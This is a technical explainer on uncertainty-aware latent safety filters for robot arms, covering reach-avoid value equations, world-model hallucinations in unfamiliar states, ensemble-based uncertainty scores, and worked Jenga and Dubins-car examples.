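# Treating high-uncertainty latent states as failures in reach-avoid safety filters

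## What does a latent safety filter do, and why does it go wrong in unfamiliar states?

A safety filter checks each action that a learned policy or human operator proposes before the robot carries it out. It lets the action through if the outcome looks safe and otherwise substitutes a fallback action. Classical filters need an engineer to write the robot's state, its physics and the forbidden region as equations, which works well for keeping a car from hitting a wall but badly for keeping soup from spilling out of a bowl. A latent safety filter learns all three from camera images and checks actions inside the learned model.

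In Jenga, a player pulls a block out of a tower and sets it on top without bringing the tower down. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, gave this task to a Franka Research 3 robot arm with one camera on its wrist and another facing the scene. Their training data held 720 recorded trajectories: 480 successes, 150 in which the arm moved at random without touching the tower, and 90 collapses. Those 90 collapses cover only a few of the ways a tower can fall, since it can go over to any side, early or late in the pull, with the block half out or the gripper snagging a neighbour. Covering more of them would require recording more failures, which is cheap in Jenga but expensive in almost any other task.

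### From camera images to a failure set

The filter is built around a learned world model. Its encoder compresses the camera images, the arm's own position readings and the model's running prediction into a vector z, called the latent state. Its latent dynamics, f, predict the next z from the current z and an action a. For the Jenga arm, z has 1,536 entries, while the two colour images together contain nearly 400,000 numbers.

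The model is trained to reconstruct the images from z and to predict latent states that match what the encoder produces once it receives the next image. After training, the dynamics can run without a camera. In this process, called imagination, the model repeatedly takes its own last prediction and a new action as input, producing a sequence of latent states for events that never took place.

The last part of the set-up is a failure classifier. People label the recorded images as safe or failed, and a small network learns to predict the labels from z. Its output is the margin function ℓ(z), a score that is negative exactly in the failure set. In older work the margin was usually a distance, such as metres to the nearest obstacle, but nobody can write down such a distance for a spilled bag of sweets. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura,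 Peters and Bajcsy, 2025), which introduced the LatentSafe filter, therefore trains a classifier on labelled observations. The training loss penalises safe images that score below a small positive constant and failed images that score above the negative of that constant.

The classifier makes labelling easy, but it only separates failed states from the rest and doesn't reliably measure how close a state is to failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a similarity score between the current latent state and an image of the failure, which does measure closeness and lets a user change the forbidden outcome at run time. With either method, the filter can only distinguish situations using information the encoder keeps. If a safe situation and an unsafe one end up with the same z, the filter must give both the same decision (*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety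 Filters for World Models*, 2026).

### Why the equation takes a minimum

The margin function detects a failure that has already happened, but a safety filter has to intervene while the failure can still be prevented. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, a robot arm lifts a green block from between two red ones, and failure means that a red block has toppled. In one recorded failed run, the red blocks began to tip at step 14, and from then on no action could save them. The margin function flagged failure only at step 28, when the red blocks were flat on the table.

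Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, computes which states are past saving in this way. Its central object is the safety value function V. Imagine that from state z the robot acts as safely as it possibly can, forever, and note the lowest margin it meets along the way. That number is V(z). *When World Models Lie* (2026) has the definition in compact form:

V(z₀) = sup over policies π of inf over times t of ℓ(zₜ)

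If V(z) is negative, the robot will enter the failure set whatever it does. The states where V is not negative make up the safe set.

Nobody can search over all policies and all times directly, so the method works one step at a time. The lowest margin from now on is the smaller of two numbers: the margin now, and the lowest margin from the next step on. The robot chooses its action to make the second as large as it can. Hence the avoid-only safety equation:

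V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) }

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect reward, uses an equation of the same form but with a sum where this one has a minimum. In a sum, good steps can offset a failure. Suppose one plan for the Jenga arm yields margins of 1, 1, −1, 1, 1 (the tower falls in the third step and the rubble then drops out of the camera's view) and a careful plan yields 0.5 five times. The sums are 3 and 2.5, so a learner that maximizes the sum prefers the plan that topples the tower. The minima are −1 and 0.5, so a learner that maximizes the minimum prefers the careful plan, because later margins cannot raise the minimum after the tower falls.

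One can try to fix this by adding a large failure penalty to the sum of rewards, but the size of the penalty then needs tuning. Nakamura and colleagues did this for the green-block task, sweeping over the reward weights to get a policy that performed well. The policy still knocked over a red block in 36% of 50 runs. With LatentSafe checking the same policy, the robot knocked over a red block in 20% of runs and completed the lift in all the others.

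The equation has a defect as it stands: it does not have a single solution. Set V to −100 everywhere, in a problem where no margin is lower than that, and both sides agree. The function one wants is the greatest solution. Learning algorithms need more than that, though. They start from an arbitrary guess and apply the equation again and again, so they need each application to shrink the error by a fixed factor, a property known as contraction. Fisac and colleagues supplied the usual repair in 2019, a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

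V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) }

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. According to *λ-Reachability* (2026), which writes the equation with the signs reversed, the discounted version has exactly one solution, and that solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1.

A discount factor γ below 1 can make the filter treat unsafe states as safe. Suppose the margin is 1 until a tower collapses and −1 from then on, and the tower will collapse in n steps whatever the robot does. The true value is −1, but the discounted equation gives 1 − 2γⁿ. At γ = 0.85 this is already positive for n = 5, so a tower five steps from certain collapse counts as safe. For their manipulation tasks, Seo and colleagues begin training at γ = 0.85 and raise it to 0.9999, where the same error appears only when the collapse is more than about 6,900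 steps away, or nearly eight minutes at 15 actions a second.

### Adding a target

A robot that only has to avoid failure can usually manage it by standing still, as Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, observe. Their reach-avoid problem therefore asks for more: get to a target set, and stay out of the failure set on the way. The target has a margin function of its own, g(z), which is not negative exactly in the target. For Jenga the target would be the states in which the pulled block lies on top of the tower. A run now scores the target margin at the moment the robot stops, or the lowest failure margin up to that moment, whichever is smaller, and the robot picks both its actions and its stopping time to make this score as high as possible. One step at a time, that becomes

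V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max{ g(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) } }

(Hsu and colleagues write it with the signs reversed and the two letters swapped.) The inner maximum is the larger of g(z), the value of stopping here, and the value of going on. The outer minimum makes V negative if the present state is a failure, whatever the inner maximum is. The states where V is not negative form the reach-avoid set.

The reach-avoid set differs from the overlap of "can reach the target" and "can stay safe forever". A state can be in the overlap but outside the reach-avoid set, because the arm may be able to finish pulling the block or hold the tower up, but not both. A tower may also be certain to fall eventually but stand long enough for the arm to place the block, which puts the state in the reach-avoid set even though it isn't in the safe set.

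The undiscounted equation can also have many solutions here, and the smallest is the correct one. Consider a robot that can only hold still beside an intact tower, with ℓ = 1 and g = −1. The equation reduces to V = min{1, max{−1, V}}, which every number from −1 to 1 satisfies. The correct value is −1 because the block never reaches the top of the tower. Larger solutions include credit for future progress that never happens. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same ambiguity in a version where a state's value is its probability of success. It rules out the extra solutions by assuming that every run eventually ends in the target or in failure.

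Hsu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by discounting, as in the avoid-only case. The one-step term that γ mixes in is now the smaller of ℓ(z) and g(z), which changes the direction of the error. For any γ below 1, their equation yields a set inside the true reach-avoid set, and this set grows to match the true one as γ approaches 1. The discounted avoid-only equation has no such guarantee.

LatentSafe and UNISafe both solve the avoid-only case, and UNISafe, by Seo and colleagues, also counts highly uncertain predictions as failures. Avoid-only is the reach-avoid problem without a target. Removing g from the first equation gives its equation, but the solution wanted is again the greatest one, because success now means avoiding failure forever. The practical reason for leaving out the target is that a value function that doesn't depend on the task can guard any task policy. Nakamura and colleagues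 used the same filter for a human operator and two different learned policies. The drawback is that V does not account for completing the task, so progress has to come entirely from the guarded policy.

### Learning V in imagination, and using it

According to Hsu and colleagues, solving the safety equation on a grid is practical only up to about five continuous state variables. The latent state of even a toy car has 544, so both latent filters approximate V by reinforcement learning. One network, the critic, estimates V. For tasks with continuous actions, a second network, the actor, learns to choose the action that leads to the highest V and serves as the fallback policy.

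Training takes place entirely inside the world model, so any failures are simulated. Each practice run starts with a random observation from the recorded data, which the encoder turns into a latent state. The dynamics model then predicts how that state changes under the learner's actions, the classifier scores every step, and the critic adjusts its estimate towards the right-hand side of the discounted equation. The runs are short, 25 steps for Nakamura and colleagues' car and at most 30 for Seo and colleagues' manipulation tasks. Nakamura and colleagues say they stop early because a longer run would drift too far from the data.

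At run time the filter encodes the current images into z, asks the world model where the proposed action would lead, and applies one rule:

execute the task action if V(f(z, a_task)) > δ; otherwise execute the fallback action

In theory δ could be zero, but engineers set it a little higher to absorb numerical errors and delays. Nakamura and colleagues use 0.4 in the block simulation and 0.3 on the real arm. They write δ as ε, which Seo and colleagues use for an uncertainty threshold. Seo and colleagues set δ to 0.1 in simulation and 0.05 for Jenga. These values can't be compared across systems because the scale of V depends on the margin function's output.

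Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on the real arm, which had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. When an operator gripped the bag by its closed end and yanked it upwards, V dropped below δ and the fallback policy took over. When the operator swung the bag from side to side, the filter slowed the motion but allowed it. When the operator gripped the bag near its opening and lifted, the filter did not intervene. They also tested the filter with a learned policy that had learned the bad grip from its demonstrations. The share of runs with a spill fell from 73.4% in 15 runs without the filter to 26.4% in 15 runs with it. Three of the four remaining spills lost only one Skittle each.

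The rule switches completely from one policy to another, and only at the last moment. Nakamura, Bishop, Man and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that this abrupt switch can undermine the original policy's task performance. They would prefer a smooth correction, but argue that the value functions current latent methods produce do not support one, partly because only the sign of the margin function marks failure.

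When the training data cover the situation well, a filter that uses learned states performs nearly as well as one that uses true states. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a simulated Dubins car, a simple vehicle model that moves at constant speed and can only steer. They trained the world model on 2,000 trajectories of random steering, then started the car from 250 states from which an exact solution could keep it clear of a round obstacle. The filter working from images succeeded from 240 of these states, compared with 246 for a filter with access to the car's true position and the true physics.

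### Where the data run out

Two kinds of uncertainty affect a world model's predictions. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. If no recorded tower ever fell towards the camera, the model has no data for predicting such a fall, and more recordings would reduce the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise inherent in the system as the robot perceives it. The camera cannot see where the Skittles lie inside the bag, so the same image and the same pull may lead to a spill one time and not another, and recording more bags would not remove this uncertainty.

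Gaps in the data can make a filter too cautious, which is annoying but not dangerous. Nakamura and colleagues retrained their car's world model on data in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter classed a state as unsafe whenever the car would have needed to turn right to get clear, because the new data contained no right turns.

A filter trained only on red Skittles bags still prevented spills with green and purple ones, and with a black cloth over the table. It did not prevent spills with classic or peanut M&Ms, whose bags are stiffer. With the classic M&Ms, it began to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. The researchers hypothesize that the encoder handled the new bags by mapping similar-looking images to similar latent states, but the dynamics model had no basis for predicting how a stiffer bag moves.

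Seo and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a simple example, again using a Dubins car. The car must avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The world model trains on images of the scene and steering commands, and the training data never show the car entering the rectangle. When the model predicts the result of actions that would drive the car in, the predicted car jumps to a safe location as soon as it crosses the edge. Generative models are prone to this kind of error because they tend to produce outputs that resemble their training data, even when the input does not. Here, the training data always show the car outside the rectangle.

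In the safety equation, that prediction gives a high V to the state one step before the rectangle, because the margin there is positive and the imagined next state is a harmless spot with a high V. Further rounds of learning pass this value back along the approach, one state at a time. The maximum over actions makes things worse, because a single wrong prediction is enough to raise V. A car that is heading for the grey circle and can no longer turn away should have a negative V. If just one of its steering commands leads to an imagined jump, the maximum selects that command and the state looks escapable. The filter can therefore miss failures that the classifier recognises. The fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest V, learns to steer for the jump.

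The same error recurs in the filter's check at run time. When the task policy proposes driving into the rectangle, the world model predicts a car safely outside it. V of that prediction exceeds δ, so the filter allows the real car to enter.

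## How are uncertain states added to the failure set?

The failure classifier scores only where the predicted car ends up. To close this loophole, Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, also scores the epistemic uncertainty of the predicted step that led there. If that score exceeds a threshold ε, the step counts as a failure, just as a collision would.

The safety equation needs a small change to allow this. Its margin ℓ(z) depends on a state, whereas the uncertainty belongs to a step, meaning a latent state together with the action the robot takes in it. Seo and colleagues bridge the gap by recording the uncertainty in the state where the step ends. The state becomes a pair (z, u), where u is the uncertainty of the step that led to z. If D(z, a) stands for the uncertainty score of action a in state z, one step of the augmented model is

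(z, u) → (f(z, a), D(z, a))

For the Jenga arm, adding u increases the state from 1,536 numbers to 1,537. The old u affects neither the next latent state nor the next u, so the value network can later work without it.

### Why the score needs the action

An alternative is to score only the predicted latent state and flag it when it looks unlike the training data. Seo and colleagues argue that this fails in the cases that matter. Once the predicted car has jumped clear of the rectangle, the training data cover its new position well, so a detector that receives only the predicted state has no basis for flagging it.

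A score of the pair (z, a) can show that a step is unfamiliar even when its predicted outcome looks ordinary. For example, the recordings may contain plenty of cars near the edge of the rectangle and plenty of hard left turns, but no car at that edge that turns left into it. Some descriptions of UNISafe, like the one in *When World Models Lie*, simplify by saying that the filter treats unfamiliar latent states as unsafe. It actually flags unfamiliar steps, and then the states they lead to.

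Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, also trace hallucinated predictions to unfamiliar pairs of latent state and action, so they keep UNISafe's margin. Their paper addresses a different problem, how to make a filter robust to disturbances that the robot cannot observe. Their method also scores latent states alone, but uses that score to constrain a simulated adversary that pushes the predicted next state towards danger. The score penalises the adversary for pushing the prediction somewhere implausible.

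### The combined margin

With u in the state, the failure rule becomes a single margin function:

ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

The term κ(ε − u) is positive while the uncertainty is below the threshold and negative above it. The constant κ > 0 converts units of uncertainty into units of margin. Because the minimum is negative as soon as either term is, the new failure set is the union of the known failures, where ℓ(z) < 0, and the OOD failures, where u > ε. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.)

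Suppose κ = 1, ε = 0.8, and the classifier gives the predicted state ℓ = 0.6, well above zero. If the step that led there had u = 0.5, the uncertainty term and the combined margin are both 0.3, so the state is still safe, but by less. If the step had u = 1.0, both are −0.2, so the step counts as a failure, and a higher ℓ would not change that.

The last point separates this margin from the usual treatment of uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed dataset. Methods there often subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward. Subtracting half of u = 1.0 from ℓ = 0.6 would leave a positive margin of 0.1, so a good predicted outcome could outweigh the fact that the prediction is untrustworthy. In the rectangle example, the good predicted outcome is itself the error, so it should not count in the step's favour.

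κ affects how early uncertainty starts to lower the margin, but not which states fail, since it never changes the sign of κ(ε − u). With ℓ = 0.6 and ε = 0.8, the uncertainty term falls below the classifier's margin ℓ once u exceeds 0.2 if κ = 1, but only once u exceeds 0.74 if κ = 10. With a large κ, the combined margin therefore stays at ℓ until u is close to ε, then drops steeply.

### Taking u back out of the value function

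Putting the combined margin into the avoid-only equation gives

V(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u), maxₐ V(f(z, a), D(z, a)) }

On the right-hand side, u occurs once. The future term does not contain it, because neither the next latent state nor the next uncertainty depends on how the robot reached z. So the other two terms form a function of z alone:

W(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a), D(z, a)) }

and the value function splits into

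V(z, u) = min{ κ(ε − u), W(z) }

W(z) is the value of being at z if one disregards how the robot got there. Substituting the split form back into the definition of W removes V and u entirely:

W(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ min{ κ(ε − D(z, a)), W(f(z, a)) } }

This form attaches the uncertainty to the action. The value of each action is the smaller of the step's uncertainty margin and the value of the state where the step ends.

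In an invented example, the car is at the edge of the rectangle, with κ = 1 and ε = 0.8. If it drives on, the model predicts a jump to an open spot with W = 0.9, but the step has an uncertainty of 1.4. If it turns away, it reaches a tighter spot with W = 0.4, and the step has an uncertainty of 0.3. Without the uncertainty term, driving on is worth 0.9 and turning away 0.4, so the maximum selects driving on. With the term, driving on is worth min{−0.6, 0.9} = −0.6 and turning away is worth min{0.5, 0.4} = 0.4, so the maximum selects the turn and 0.4 is passed back along the approach. A car too close to the grey circle to turn away also no longer gets a positive value from an imagined jump, provided the jump's uncertainty is above ε.

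The derivation also explains why the critic in the training code does not take u as an input, even though the augmented state includes it. Seo and colleagues train a critic Q(z, a) on the latent state and the action, and the uncertainty enters only through the margin in the training target. The critic doesn't need u because W does not depend on it and D(z, a) is a function of z and a. Discounting makes the split slightly inexact. The two sides can differ by 1 − γ times a difference between margins, which is at most 0.0002 at the final γ of 0.9999 if margins range from −1 to 1.

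In the target as written, the margin stored with each imagined step is that of (z, u), the state where the step begins, so u belongs to the previous step. Taken literally, this could give the critic two different targets for one input, if imagined runs reach similar latent states sometimes by familiar steps and sometimes by unfamiliar ones. Assigning D(z, a) to the pair (z, a), as the equation for W does, avoids the conflict. The conflict may be mild in practice, because z includes a running summary of past actions, so different routes to the same place leave somewhat different latent states.

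### Two checks at run time

The deployed filter follows from the same split. For the proposed action a_task, the world model predicts the next latent state z′ as before, and an ensemble of predictors described below computes the uncertainty of the step, u′ = D(z, a_task). The action may go ahead only if V(z′, u′) exceeds δ. Since V is a minimum of two terms, both terms have to exceed δ, so Seo and colleagues check them one after the other:

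execute the fallback action if D(z, a_task) > ε, or if the critic's value at z′ is at most δ; otherwise execute the task action

The uncertainty check rejects a hallucinated z′ even if its value is high, because D(z, a_task), unlike the value, depends on the step that led there. A familiar step towards a state from which every escape is unfamiliar passes the uncertainty check but fails the value check. The filter does not need to store u from one moment to the next.

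The two checks do not quite match the margin given above. If V(z′, u′) must exceed δ, then κ(ε − u′) must too, so u′ must stay below ε − δ/κ, not just ε. With ε = 0.8, κ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.7. A step with u′ = 0.75 has V of at most 0.05, so it should trigger the fallback under the equation, but it passes the first check.

The mismatch comes from an inconsistency in the paper. In the main text, Seo and colleagues define the penalty as κ(ε − u), which grows with the uncertainty. In the appendix, they describe a penalty that drops to a flat −κ once the uncertainty passes ε, and they argue there that the two checks are equivalent to the condition on V. Under the flat version, the combined margin is ℓ(z) up to the threshold and −κ beyond it, and the two checks are exactly right. Their tables of training settings give no value for κ, so it is unclear which version they used to train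 the filters in the experiments.

The growing and flat penalties give the same safe set, at least without discounting, because the safe set depends only on the signs of the margins, but they give different fallback policies. The growing penalty favours more familiar steps even below the threshold, whereas the flat one does not distinguish among them. The difference is sharper when every available action is above the threshold. The growing penalty then favours less uncertain steps, while under the flat penalty all the actions tie at −κ unless one leads to something even worse. A robot that has already strayed into unfamiliar territory is in this position, so anyone who rebuilds the filter should choose between the two penalties deliberately.

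### Measuring disagreement without counting noise

The uncertainty score D(z, a) must be high where the model lacks data and low where the outcome is merely noisy. For example, friction varies from one Jenga pull to the next. If the score included that variation, the filter would forbid ordinary pulls that appear in hundreds of recordings.

Seo and colleagues compute the score from an ensemble of K small networks that each predict the next latent state. They first train the world model and freeze it. The encoder then turns the recorded trajectories into triples of latent state, action and next latent state, and each network learns to predict the third from the first two. The networks have five layers and start from different random weights. The car experiments use ten networks, and the block and Jenga experiments use five.

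Each network outputs a bell curve for every entry of the next latent state, with a mean μ and a variance σ². Its training loss for one entry with true value x is

(μ − x)² / σ² + log σ²

A network can reduce the penalty for a miss by widening its curve, but the second term of the loss grows with the width. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared miss, so where the recorded outcomes scatter, every network learns a wide curve centred in roughly the same place. Where there are no recordings, training doesn't push the networks towards the same answer, and their different starting weights tend to leave them with different means. The distance between the curves therefore reflects epistemic uncertainty, and their width reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

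Seo and colleagues give reasons for using small separate predictors instead of the more common approach, which is to train several copies of the world model's own dynamics. The world model learns its latent space and its dynamics together, so each copy would have to learn a target that changes during training. World models are also large and getting larger, while the separate predictors take only 2 to 4 GB of graphics memory, and computing the latent state and its uncertainty takes less than 0.1 seconds on an ordinary desktop. According to *When World Models Lie*, one filtering step took 17.42 milliseconds with UNISafe and 18.09 with LatentSafe, so the ensemble added no visible delay. However, the score measures disagreement among the small predictors, not error in the world model. A later section covers cases where the predictors agree and the world model is wrong.

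To turn K bell curves into one number, Seo and colleagues use the Jensen–Rényi divergence. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The divergence takes the entropy of the average of the K distributions and subtracts the average of their separate entropies:

D = H(average of the K predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

If all the networks predict the same curve, the average is that same curve and the difference is zero, however wide the curve is. If the networks predict equally wide curves in different places, the average is more spread out than any of them and the difference is positive. With the ordinary Shannon entropy there is no closed formula for a mixture of bell curves, and estimating it by sampling is slow when the latent state has over a thousand entries. Seo and colleagues therefore use Rényi's entropy of order 2, H(p) = −log ∫ p(x)² dx, because the integral of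 a product of two bell curves has a simple form. Let μᵢ and Cᵢ be the mean and covariance that network i predicts, and define the overlap of networks i and j as

Sᵢⱼ = |Cᵢ + Cⱼ|^(−1/2) · exp( −½ (μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ (Cᵢ + Cⱼ)⁻¹ (μᵢ − μⱼ) )

The score is then

D = −log[ (1/K²) ∑ᵢ∑ⱼ Sᵢⱼ ] + (1/K) ∑ᵢ log Sᵢᵢ

The smallest case shows how noise enters. Two networks predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ, and their means lie a distance Δ apart. The overlap of either network with itself is 1/(σ√2), and their overlap with each other is that same number times exp(−Δ²/4σ²). The common factor cancels, which leaves

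D = −log[ ½ (1 + exp(−Δ²/4σ²)) ]

If the means are two standard deviations apart, the score is about 0.38. If the noise σ triples while the distance Δ between the means stays the same, the curves largely overlap and the score falls to about 0.05. The variance of the means, a simpler score, would be the same in both cases because it does not contain σ.

The score also has an upper bound. With two networks, it approaches log 2, or about 0.69, as Δ grows and the exponential vanishes. With K networks, all the overlaps are positive, so leaving out the ones between different networks can only raise the score. This leaves log K, minus the log of the average Sᵢᵢ, plus the average of log Sᵢᵢ. The average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so the score cannot exceed log K. That is about 1.61 for the five networks of the Jenga filter and 2.30 for the ten in the car experiments.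 The threshold ε must be below this bound. Otherwise, no step's score can exceed ε, the OOD failure set is empty, and UNISafe reduces to LatentSafe.

A high-dimensional latent state can reach the ceiling quickly, because small disagreements add up across the entries. Suppose two networks predict all 1,536 entries of the Jenga state with equal noise, and their means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in every entry. The exponent is then 1,536 × 0.01 / 4 = 3.84, and the score is 0.67 out of a possible 0.69. Near the ceiling, the score is almost the same for somewhat unfamiliar steps and extremely unfamiliar ones. The ceiling also limits the growing penalty, which cannot fall below κ(ε − log K). For ε = 0.8 and five networks, that limit is about −0.81κ, not far from the flat penalty of −κ.

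The score can fall below zero. Two networks that predict the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 10 get a score of about −0.09. So at order 2, disagreement about the noise can lower the score when it should raise it. The effect also accumulates over many entries. If the means are identical and the standard deviations differ by 1% in all 1,536 entries, the formula gives about −6.3, and moving the means apart cannot bring the score back above zero. Seo and colleagues do not discuss this case. How often trained ensembles come near it is an empirical question, but the possibility is a reason to look at the two terms of the score separately when a filter lets strange steps through.

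### A test on a failure that is missing from the data

Seo and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty score can stand in for missing failure examples by training without any. They used a simulated Dubins car that drives at 1 metre per second and can go straight or turn left or right at a fixed rate. The car fails if its vertical position p_y goes above 0.6 or below −0.6, so it has to stay in a corridor 1.2 metres wide. The training data consist of 1,000 trajectories that never leave the corridor. With no failures in the data, a classifier can't learn to recognise them, and LatentSafe would call every state safe. The filter can therefore identify failures only through uncertainty.

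A good filter has to treat as unsafe not only the edge of the corridor but also the states from which the car can no longer avoid it. At its sharpest turn the car follows a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres, so a car on the centre line that faces the edge head-on needs 0.8 metres to turn away and has only 0.6.

Because the car's true physics are known, Seo and colleagues could compute the exact safe set on a grid and compare the learned value function with it. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of safe states that the filter classifies as safe and the share of unsafe states that it classifies as unsafe. A filter that classifies every state as safe scores 0.5. They also ran the learned policy from random starting states and counted the runs without a failure. They repeated the procedure with other uncertainty scores, setting each threshold from the same held-out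 data.

| Uncertainty score | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called safe | Balanced accuracy | Share of safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.049 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.967 |
| Variance of the ensemble's means | 0.028 | 0.888 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Variance across copies of the world model's dynamics | 0.024 | 0.846 | 0.911 | 0.925 |
| Largest noise level that any network predicts | 0.119 | 0.785 | 0.834 | 0.790 |
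| Density of (z, a) | 0.123 | 0.981 | 0.929 | 0.769 |
| Density of z alone | 0.438 | 0.993 | 0.778 | 0.640 |

The density scores come from a separate model that estimates how common a latent state, or a pair of latent state and action, is in the training data. Scoring the latent state z alone does worst in closed loop. The filter labels 99% of safe states safe, but also 44% of unsafe ones, which fits the argument about familiar-looking predictions. Seo and colleagues write that this score often mistakes safe, familiar states for unfamiliar ones, but their rates show that its main fault is labeling unsafe states safe. The rates only make sense if "positive" means "safe", since loosening the threshold raises both.

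Adding the action to the density lowers the share of missed states from 44% to 12% and raises balanced accuracy to 0.929, the same as for the variance of the ensemble's means. Yet only 0.769 of its runs are safe, against 0.938 for the variance filter. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to false alarms and missed dangers, but only a missed danger can cause a crash. The fallback policy also steers toward states whose value is overestimated. The Jensen–Rényi filter misses slightly more states than the variance filter and still drives more safely, so it must matter where the missed states are, as well as how many there are.

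The case for the Jensen–Rényi divergence is weaker than the case for scoring steps. It beats the variance of the means by 0.011 in balanced accuracy and 0.029 in the share of safe runs, and Seo and colleagues give no error bars for either. They attribute the small gap to the car's simple motion, which has little noise for the divergence to discount. That is plausible, and it means this test can hardly show the advantage the divergence is supposed to have. Someone who wants a simpler filter for a nearly noise-free system could reasonably use the variance.

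The corridor is also a favourable setting because everything beyond its edges is both unfamiliar and forbidden. In a companion experiment, the car had to avoid a round obstacle in the middle of the frame, and driving out of the frame was safe. The data did not cover the area outside, so the combined margin would have counted it as a failure. To prevent this, Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty whenever the car was outside the frame. A robot with only cameras could not make this exception.

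## What does “safe” mean once uncertainty counts as failure?

In a filter that uses only known failures, a negative safety value means the robot will enter the failure set whatever it does. UNISafe's value can also be negative because the robot would have to take a step that the model has too little data to predict. The equation for W, the value of a latent state z regardless of how the robot got there, shows which states remain in the safe set.

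### The largest set the robot can stay in

Call an action confident in state z if its uncertainty D(z, a) is at most ε, and call z known-safe if the failure classifier gives it a margin ℓ(z) of zero or more. The safe set, where W(z) ≥ 0, is the largest set of known-safe states from each of which some confident action leads back into the set. The proof below does not come from Seo and colleagues' paper, but it needs only their equation and some simplifications: a deterministic model, no discounting, and a finite choice of actions, such as the toy car's three steering commands. The equation is

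W(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ min{ κ(ε − D(z, a)), W(f(z, a)) } }

If W(z) ≥ 0, every term in the minimum is non-negative, so ℓ(z) ≥ 0 and z is known-safe. The best action must also make both inner terms non-negative, so its uncertainty is at most ε and it leads to a state where W ≥ 0, which is also in the safe set.

We still have to show that no larger set has this property. Let K be any set of known-safe states from each of which some confident action leads back into K. A robot that starts in K can take such actions forever. Neither the classifier's margin nor ε − D is ever negative along the way, so the lowest margin of the whole run is at least zero. W(z) is the lowest margin under the best possible behaviour, so it is also at least zero for every z in K, and K lies inside the safe set. This half of the argument relies on taking the greatest solution of the equation.

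Suppose an engineer removes every action with uncertainty above ε and solves the ordinary avoid-only equation with the remaining actions, counting a state with no actions left as a failure. By the same argument, this gives the same safe set as marking uncertain steps as failures. The numerical values differ, but their signs agree.

An invented Jenga example with ε = 0.8 shows how the set takes shape:

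| State | Action | Predicted next state | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | wait | at rest | 0.1 |
| At rest | grip the block | gripping | 0.2 |
| Gripping | let go | at rest | 0.2 |
| Gripping | pull | half out | 0.3 |
| Half out | keep pulling | leaning | 0.3 |
| Half out | twist and pull | on top | 1.1 |
| Leaning | anything | collapsed | 0.4 |
| On top | wait | on top | 0.1 |

The calculation starts with every state except the collapsed tower, which is the only known failure, and removes any state whose confident actions all lead outside the set. It removes "leaning" first, because that state leads only to collapse. It then removes "half out", because the twist is too uncertain and the one confident action leads to "leaning". "Gripping" stays because the arm can let go. The safe set is "at rest", "gripping" and "on top", so the filter allows the arm to grip the block but not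 to pull it. Without the uncertainty term, "half out" would also stay in the set because of the twist, an action the model has hardly any data about.

The full value function, V(z, u) = min{κ(ε − u), W(z)}, also requires that the step that brought the robot to z had low uncertainty.

### Reaching a target through confident steps

UNISafe has no target, but the same reasoning extends to the reach-avoid problem. (This extension is not in Seo and colleagues' paper either.) With the target margin g(z), the equation becomes

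W(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max{ g(z), maxₐ min{ κ(ε − D(z, a)), W(f(z, a)) } } }

and the correct solution is now the smallest one.

The score of a plan (its actions and its stopping time) is the same minimum as before, but now also includes the uncertainty margin of each step. The score is non-negative exactly when the plan ends in the target, passes only through known-safe states and takes only confident steps. W(z) is the best score of any plan, so the reach-avoid set contains the states from which confident steps can take the robot to the target without a known failure. The only exceptions are states with a value of exactly zero, where plans may get ever closer to the target without reaching it.

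One can build this set outwards from the target. The calculation starts with the known-safe target states and repeatedly adds every known-safe state from which a confident action leads to a state already included, until there are none left to add. The avoid-only calculation instead starts with all known-safe states and removes some.

Suppose the target in the Jenga example is "on top". The only route there goes through the twist, which is missing from the data, so the reach-avoid set contains only "on top". "At rest" and "gripping" are in the avoid-only safe set, because the arm can wait or let go, but it cannot reach the target from either using only steps the model is confident about. A gap in the data therefore has a much larger effect once there is a target. If every route crosses the gap, a reach-avoid filter rejects every starting position until somebody records the missing manoeuvre.

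The benefit is that an imagined jump into the target, such as a hallucinated step that puts the block on top of the tower, no longer counts as success.

### Harmless but excluded, dangerous but included

A state outside the safe set has a negative value, which means that, according to the model, no sequence of actions keeps the robot in states that are both familiar and known to be safe. Harm may still be avoidable, as in the example, where the twist might well save the half-pulled block.

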